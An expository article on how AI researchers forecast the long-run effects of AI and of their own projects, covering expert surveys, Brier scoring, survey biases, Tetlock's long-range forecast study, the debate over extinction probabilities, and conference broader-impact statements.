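# How AI researchers forecast the long-run effects of their work, and how they keep the forecasts current

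## What AI researchers forecast about their own field

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what it will change, usually with a date and a probability. Such speculation goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design successively better machines. Systematic surveys of the people who build AI systems are much more recent. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, and several other groups have since started exercises of their own.

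These forecasting exercises mix two kinds of prediction. A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, such as the best score any system will reach on some test by the end of next year. An effect forecast is about what AI will change in the world, such as jobs, revenue, science or the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers can agree about capabilities and still disagree widely about effects. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most gave similar forecasts of capabilities, with AI getting better at coding, then mathematics, then AI research itself, but predictions diverged about what would happen after that.

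Nearly all the forecasts in circulation are also about the whole field. A researcher who wants to know what their own project will lead to has a harder job, because someone else may get the same result six months later, and the project's effect is only the difference it makes to a field that is moving anyway. The big surveys don't ask about that. The closest the AI Impacts survey comes is a question about how many years it will take before machines could do the job of an AI researcher. One in ten of the people who saw it in 2023 left it blank, the highest rate for any ordinary question that year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. (The question may just be an awkward one.)

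### Probabilities, dates and scores

A probability forecast gives the chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date. To judge the forecast afterwards, people need a scoring method and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event happened.

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a researcher gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass some exam by the end of next year, and one does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

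Under this rule, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If the true chance is 70%, a researcher who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A colleague who also believes 70% but says 90% to sound more decisive can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About seven in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, so one miss at 70% doesn't count against them. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Someone who gives each of ten events a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if five of them happen, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

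A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known, so a forecast for 2042 can't be scored until 2042, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored.

The median date in a forecast is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, and the mode is the most likely date. The two usually differ for AI milestones, because a milestone can't arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late or never. For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 50% over later years or never, the mode is 2028 and the median is the end of 2031. Two people with this same forecast could appear to disagree if one gave the mode and the other gave the median.

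### Whom the main exercises ask

AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It invites every researcher it can reach who has published at leading AI venues (two venues in the early rounds, six since 2023) and pays them to respond. The first three rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth and latest round.

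The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, made forecasts alone and then argued in teams. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%. That was the AI specialists' figure, and the superforecasters' was well under 1%. The tournament closed shortly before ChatGPT came out, so its AI forecasts were made before most people started paying attention to AI.

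The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* column, LEAP collects specific, measurable predictions from experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and scores the predictions over time. Because each wave surveys the same people, LEAP can track how individuals change their minds, which a survey with a fresh sample each round can't do. However, it includes only people whom the organisers recruited and who agreed to keep participating.

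AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers on AI, runs a yearly survey with a much shorter horizon. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents could predict, among other things, the best score an AI would reach by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from the evaluation group METR. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so AI Digest could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. All questions were optional, so the set of respondents varies by question, and people who volunteer for a forecasting survey are unlikely to be typical of researchers.

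The AI Futures Project is a small group that writes scenarios and builds models from its own judgement, without polling anyone. Its best-known product, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a story with specific dates in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, as AI systems take over AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites a 2026 successor, the AI Futures Model, by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Kokotajlo. The group released another update in November 2026, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Four named modellers are too few to be a useful sample, and their agreement is weak evidence, but their assumptions are explicit, so outsiders can dispute them.

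### What researchers expect

Respondents to the latest ESPAI answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The 2042 date is the year when a curve combining the respondents' forecasts reaches 50%, which needn't be the year a typical respondent would name. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, with some given the years and others the probabilities. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls. Respondents are also told to assume that science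 continues without major disruption, so the date leaves out futures in which it is disrupted. The wording of the question makes a large difference. The 50% date was 2042 for the automation of every task but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, a gap that the survey team can't fully explain, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The ESPAI question that made headlines asks researchers for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. With three versions of the question pooled, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

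Answers vary widely around the median. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That criticism is fair if the aim is to extract one probability and act on it. In Grace's view, the survey mainly refutes the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about catastrophe. A quarter of respondents answered 25% or more, which does refute it, however much the other answers vary. She also says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and wants people to treat them as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are probably better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

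A 10% probability also means little without a definition of the outcome. IDM describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would therefore count, but it would fall far short of the ESPAI definition. The MIT panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

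Extinction isn't what preoccupies most researchers day to day, either. When ESPAI asked about scenarios over the next thirty years, 83% called AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For powerful AI with badly set goals it was 46%. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. The results are compatible, since a person can put 10% on a disaster and still name something else when a form asks for their biggest worry. (That survey had a 4% response rate, by AI Impacts' account, which is an account from a competitor.)

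LEAP's experts expect large effects too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

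AI researchers' best-known capability forecast has already been resolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave around 81% or more, and another quarter gave around 30% or less. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved using AI. Under the Brier rule, where lower is better, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, 81% scores about 0.04, and 30% scores 0.49. These scores do not reflect how early the proof came, about thirteen years before the deadline.

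### Who is missing from the numbers

For the latest ESPAI round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate biases the results if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, and researchers who already worry about AI may be more likely to respond.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against serious nonresponse bias, though it comes from the 2023 round, when 15% responded. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and around 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few people quit at the extinction questions. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little or no thought reported the same median risk as everyone else, 5% at the time.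 Some skew remained. Women took part at about two-thirds of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also under-represented, and they expected HLMI sooner. Grace cites an analysis that predicts a response rate of roughly 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

ESPAI finds its respondents through publications, so it misses researchers who don't publish at the venues it covers. Staff at the frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, see new systems first, but these companies have been publishing less at those venues. According to the survey's report, their staff are probably under-represented.

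The limited evidence suggests that the absence of frontier lab staff pushes the forecast dates later. Murphy and colleagues write that most LEAP forecasts "fall far short" of what the leaders of AI labs say about imminent superintelligence, and in the interviews by Field and colleagues, it was the frontier staff who mostly saw a clear path ahead. There may be a bias in the other direction at the same time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the concern that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since optimism is one reason to join it.

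The other weakness is that the answers date from December 2024, and a lot has happened since. The closest thing to an update is a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two-thirds therefore think AGI already exists or will by about 2031. The poll defined AGI as able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. That is a much lower bar than HLMI, so the difference between these figures and 2042 shouldn't be read as a trend. Oddly, 52.4% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some respondents expect that breakthrough very soon.

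### What 25 researchers said at length

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, out of 182 they invited. The interviews are useful for the reasons behind forecasts, which surveys mostly leave out. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three others worked in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven through a literature search on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

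The participants were already interested in AI that does AI research, so although twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, this is weak evidence about the profession at large. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories for the charts.

Seventeen participants described roughly the same progression, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then takes over sub-tasks while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for machines. The most common proposed limit was computing power, raised in eleven interviews. Only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself, but sixteen transcripts contain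 doubts that it would lead to explosive growth.

Many also expected the public to see less of the process. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. But the body of the paper reports that, of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, ten expected the systems to stay internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. If the ten are right, outside forecasters will be working from older models than the companies' most capable ones.

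The sharpest division was between frontier lab staff and academics. Lab staff mostly thought incremental improvement would lead to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One lab researcher said that people inside the labs have watched sceptical arguments turn out false for years. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that talk of an intelligence explosion can get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics answered that labs depend on investors and have every incentive to over-promise, and some lab staff conceded that believers are the ones who leave academia to join the labs. These explanations of why people hold their views don't show which side is right.

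Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds. The most frequent answer, coding ability, gave the two camps a common indicator to watch. Respondents often described it in terms of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. One frontier researcher, who assumed that the horizon at 50% success doubles every four months, said it would take about five more doublings to reach 40 hours, a working week. At that pace, five doublings take 20 months, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in the spring of 2027.

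## Why long-run effects are hard to forecast

If an AI system can finish a week of software work in a test, its effects outside the test still depend on whether somebody builds a product around it, whether organisations use the product, and how managers, regulators and courts respond. A forecast of those effects can therefore be wrong even if the capability forecast behind it is right.

### From a result to an effect

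Suppose a research group has an idea for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records, and wants to forecast whether its method will noticeably cut sepsis deaths nationwide within ten years. Using invented numbers, the group estimates a 90% chance that the method works on old records, 60% that a company turns it into a product that works on live patients, 50% that most hospitals adopt the product, and 50% that hospitals reorganise enough for staff to act on the warnings in time. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the group can multiply them to get 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.135, or about 14%.

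The uncertainty also grows at each link. If every figure could be ten percentage points too high or too low, the forecast for the first step ranges from 80% to 100%, but the forecast for the whole chain ranges from 6% to 25%. All four errors are unlikely to go the same way, although a group that is too hopeful about its product is probably too hopeful about adoption as well. The 14% is only the chance that this project reduces deaths. The chance that deaths fall at all is higher, because a rival's method or a better blood test could also reduce them.

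*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis built by the hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests gave it information that it could never have in time to be useful.

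Adoption can take much longer than invention. In the electricity example, nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Even a forecaster who fully understood the motors could have misjudged the timing of their effect by decades.

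Some effects need fewer steps. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They expect slow effects on jobs but don't rely on slow adoption to protect against misuse. The AI Futures Project goes further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every step and still differ by decades on how long the whole process takes.

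### Trends, warnings and late feedback

Most forecasts extend a trend. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave two reasons why this goes wrong. Shannon said that people extrapolate in a straight line although science tends to grow exponentially, so their forecasts are usually too conservative. They also miss new kinds of technology and instead predict improvements to existing ones, such as faster trains. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in a study of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

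Even a forecaster who expects exponential growth can get the rate wrong. Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" model estimated when it would become affordable to train human-level AI, using the human brain as a guide to the computing power required. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecasts of company spending and computing prices were close. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the actual rate by about 240.

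A forecast can also change what happens. In the late 1990s programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the warning was exaggerated. Forecasters usually handle this problem by making conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event if a stated condition holds. For example, astronomers can give the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to divert it.

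The condition "if nobody does anything" is hard to define for AI. A reader made this point in reply to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so a world with powerful AI and no safety work isn't a realistic baseline. Conditional forecasts can still be useful, but the condition has to be specific, such as whether a particular law passes.

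The hardest problem is that feedback comes so late. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and they get thousands of chances to improve. A researcher who makes a 25-year forecast at 30 finds out at 55, and a second forecast made then can't be checked until the researcher is 80.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found little to learn from them. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but gave no standard of reliability. A 1967 forecast gave an exact number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Most of the forecasts had no probabilities. There was also usually no record of what a simple method would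 have predicted at the time, so he couldn't tell an impressive forecast from an easy one.

### Researchers as forecasters of their own field

AI researchers help cause what they predict. They choose which problems to work on, and a forecast of fast progress can speed progress up by attracting money and students. Their careers also depend on other people's expectations. In 1982 Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher at MIT, recalled that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

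Some early forecasts were badly wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his forecast back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right, since no such system existed by 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so there are no probabilities to score.

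Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how bad the early forecasts were. Simon is often quoted as saying in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in services that involve meeting customers face to face. He made a very bold capability forecast and a more cautious effect forecast, but people remember only the first. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, expected human-level AI in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains several obvious errors.

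The record of past forecasts also has a selection problem. Of 65 individual forecasts in one well-known collection, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early researchers published no dates at all, and the cautious ones may have had less reason to. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In the last few years, AI capabilities have mostly advanced faster than forecast, which contradicts the view that AI researchers always promise too much.

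Technical knowledge doesn't seem to have been enough to forecast AI well. Muehlhauser judges that the best early critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, who argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers barely responded, and when they did, they often misrepresented his argument. Being an outsider also wasn't enough, since the librarian Mortimer Taube tried in 1961 to rule out machine intelligence with a theorem in mathematical logic, and Muehlhauser found his argument unpersuasive. Building a system and predicting its future require different skills. Forecasting also depends on some knowledge of how often similar things have happened and practice in expressing doubt as a number.

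### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best evidence on long-range judgement comes from politics. In a study by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields at predicting events up to five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that expert accuracy fell towards chance at longer ranges, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite the study as showing that it falls to chance after five years.

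Tetlock had also asked some longer-range questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored them once 25 years had passed. In 1988, 13 people gave the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, along with 40 about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The team chose things that rarely change to give the forecasters a fair chance.

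The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "no change" rule always forecasts a 0% chance of change. The "base rate" rule assigns every case the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecaster or rule | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
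| Nuclear: "no change" rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear: "base rate" rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: "base rate" rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders both became less accurate at longer time horizons, and the error grew about 2.5 times faster for borders. Nuclear specialists still did well at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% probability to the countries that did test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage at any time horizon, and at 25 years everyone's border forecasts were only a little better than the base rate.

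Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a nuclear bomb is much better defined than the causes of secession. If so, forecasting AI's effects on jobs or politics is probably more like forecasting secession than forecasting bomb-building, since those effects depend on what organisations and governments decide.

This evidence is thin. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers in the period, and only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with steps of ten points, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The authors say that they asked easy questions in a "placid period of history". They also report that the specialists' advantage remains when only the hard cases are counted, which answers the objection that it came from ruling out countries like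 Sweden.

People in the study often underestimated how risk accumulates over time, a mistake that can affect any long-run forecast. If an event has a constant probability *f* per period, its probability over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a 10% chance in five years implies a 41% chance in 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-run figures than this formula implies, as if they had anchored on their first number. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Averaging several people's forecasts also helped, especially at 25 years.

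The team also extended the curves beyond 25 years. At just over 50 years, both groups' projected scores on the border questions reach the score of someone who always answers 50%. That projection is only suggestive, because it rests on three forecast distances and assumes that the world keeps behaving as it did.

### The dispute over distant probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but there is no comparable theory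 of AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 XPT tournament, the middle half of AI specialists' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Track records, which normally help people decide whom to believe, can fail to show who is better at forecasting unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take around a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It would take around a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another standard measure, which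 penalizes confident errors more heavily.

Those numbers depend a lot on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, a rough calculation gives about a thousand questions under the logarithmic score. A test that size is feasible in principle, but it would only show skill on the kinds of rare event it includes, and skill at predicting bank failures might not carry over to AI.

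Tetlock's data show how much a forecaster's score can depend on one event. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had been used, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell whether 5% was a good estimate or a lucky one.

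This is a strong case against precise figures for extinction, but not against all forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, because those forecasts can be scored often enough to show who forecasts well. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepts that expert guesses may be the best available evidence on catastrophic risk. But he recommends that analysts also ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than probabilities.

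The main reply to the sceptics is that decisions rest on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a lab can spend $1 million on a safeguard that is certain to prevent a $200 million accident. The spending is worth it, on average, if the chance of the accident is above 0.5%. A lab that understands this and declines is acting as though the chance were lower. Refusing to name a number makes that assumption harder to criticise. Katja Grace, who defends the AI Impacts surveys on much the same grounds, calls the dismissal of subjective probabilities "very wrong and misguided" in her blog post *How do we make uncertainty usable*. She also suggests trying to produce numbers that ordinary risk procedures would accept.

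The sceptics make implicit forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader objected that the same uncertainty applies to that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that do some good whatever the true risk is. That's sensible when such policies exist, and funding research or defending hospitals against cyberattacks probably qualifies. But they acknowledge that the better choice sometimes depends on how risky AI is. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if AI becomes uncontrollable. Anyone deciding on open release has to judge which is more likely.

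Early forecasts are the most useful, because a new technology is still easy to change, but they are also the least reliable. If people wait until the effects are clear, the technology will be so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

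### How far ahead the evidence reaches

The Tetlock study supports probability forecasts five to ten years ahead for things that change slowly. It supports such forecasts 25 years ahead only where specialists understand the mechanism well, and the evidence for that comes from very few cases.

AI is a harder subject, because it changes fast and its effects depend on many people's decisions. Forecasters have recently missed by wide margins when predicting AI benchmark results only a year or two ahead. AI Impacts' first survey dates from 2016, so hardly any of researchers' probability forecasts about AI are more than ten years old. Nobody can yet say from experience how accurate such forecasts are over longer periods.

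A reasonable working rule is to give specific probabilities for effects up to about five years ahead and wide ranges for effects up to about ten. Beyond that, a number is still useful for showing what a decision assumes, but the difference between a 10% and a 20% chance of something in 2050 shouldn't be read as information about the world. It's more useful to work out which effects are possible and what would make each more likely.

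## Listing the possible effects of a research project

A team should start by listing the project's possible effects, because it can't forecast an effect it hasn't thought of. The list doesn't need probabilities yet, and it should start out too long. Silly entries are easy to delete later, but a harm left off the list gets no forecast and probably no safeguard.

### Working through a project

The intended uses are the easiest to list. An entry should cover who would use the result, what they would use it for, and what they would stop doing once they had it, which authors often forget. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical device that lets disabled people do a task alone that used to require a paid helper. Support becomes cheaper and easier to get, but the helper may lose a job, and the user may lose company they valued.

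The list should include harms from misuse and harms that involve no misuse. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors to consider harms from systems that work as intended, systems that give wrong results in ordinary use, and systems that people misuse. For example, a government can use a working face recognition system to identify everyone at a protest, the police can arrest the wrong person because of a mistaken match, and a stalker can use the system to find the name of a stranger in a photo.

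For each use and misuse, the team should name the groups of people affected, because "society" is too vague to forecast anything about. Many of these people will never use the system, such as the workers who do the task today or the people whose photos are in the training data.

Second-order effects come from how people respond. Suppose a tool makes it easy to write a good job application. Applicants send out more applications, and employers who can't read them all rely on personal recommendations instead. People without connections are then worse off, even though the tool works as promised. Asking "and then what?" two or three times is usually enough, because each further step makes the forecast less certain.

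The team also has to consider the effects of copies of its work, which may lack the original's safeguards. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A list of effects is therefore incomplete if it covers only the version with safeguards.

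The last step is to work out what would have happened without the project, since only the difference counts as its effect. A project can bring a technology sooner, and it can also change the technology's form, for example by making it free to download when a rival would have sold it. Researchers often excuse harms by saying that someone else would have built the technology. The same argument applies equally to the benefits, but researchers rarely discount those for this reason.

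### What conferences have asked for

Hecht and colleagues first published their proposal in 2018, as members of an academy run by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They objected that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their research and leave out the harms, as if doctors wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects. They argued that peer reviewers should insist that papers and grant applications discuss all reasonable impacts, including the bad ones, with supporting references. As a starting rule, they considered a harm reasonable to expect if it had received significant media coverage. Under their proposal, conferences would still publish papers that did more harm than good, but reviewers of grant applications would be very critical of such projects.

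Hecht and colleagues answered the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology by arguing that authors already make such predictions whenever they justify a project by the good it will do. I think this shows that the objection is inconsistent, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate. The media rule also requires little long-run forecasting, since it mostly catches harms that people already know about.

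They expected some authors to paste in stock phrases, and thought that even this would improve on silence.

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. In around 10% of papers, the statement was effectively an opt-out, sometimes just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

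Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. A fifth of the statements contained no synonym for "negative", though the opt-outs could account for half of those. Word counts are a crude measure, as the team admits. For example, an author who writes that a method could help hospitals claims a benefit without using any word on the list.

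Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements closely. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy and 10% the environment. Only 6% discussed labour, which now seems a serious omission. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any. Others wrote only about effects on their own technical field, and at least one paper considered only the next six months.

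In a separate survey of NeurIPS authors, the vast majority had spent under two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Some may also have misunderstood the task, because they knew "broader impact" from grant applications, where it is closer in meaning to "benefits". Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit and societal needs, so applicants have little reason to mention harms.

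In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section and introduced a checklist. The chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. One drawback was that the new discussions counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statements.

NeurIPS (2026) still uses the checklist. It expects authors to consider negative impacts but doesn't require a separate section on them. Authors answer yes, no or "N/A" to a question about broader impacts and justify the answer in a sentence or two. They should point out any direct path from the work to a harmful application, but they needn't mention that a generic method for training neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. This exemption spares authors from writing empty statements, but it also excuses the people whose work may have the largest long-run effects, since a better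 general training method speeds up the work built on it.

ICML, another leading conference, still required a separate impact statement in 2026. However, it supplies a sentence that authors may copy word for word to state that their work has many potential consequences, none of which needs highlighting. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, remarked that she would expect authors to be thinking this anyway.

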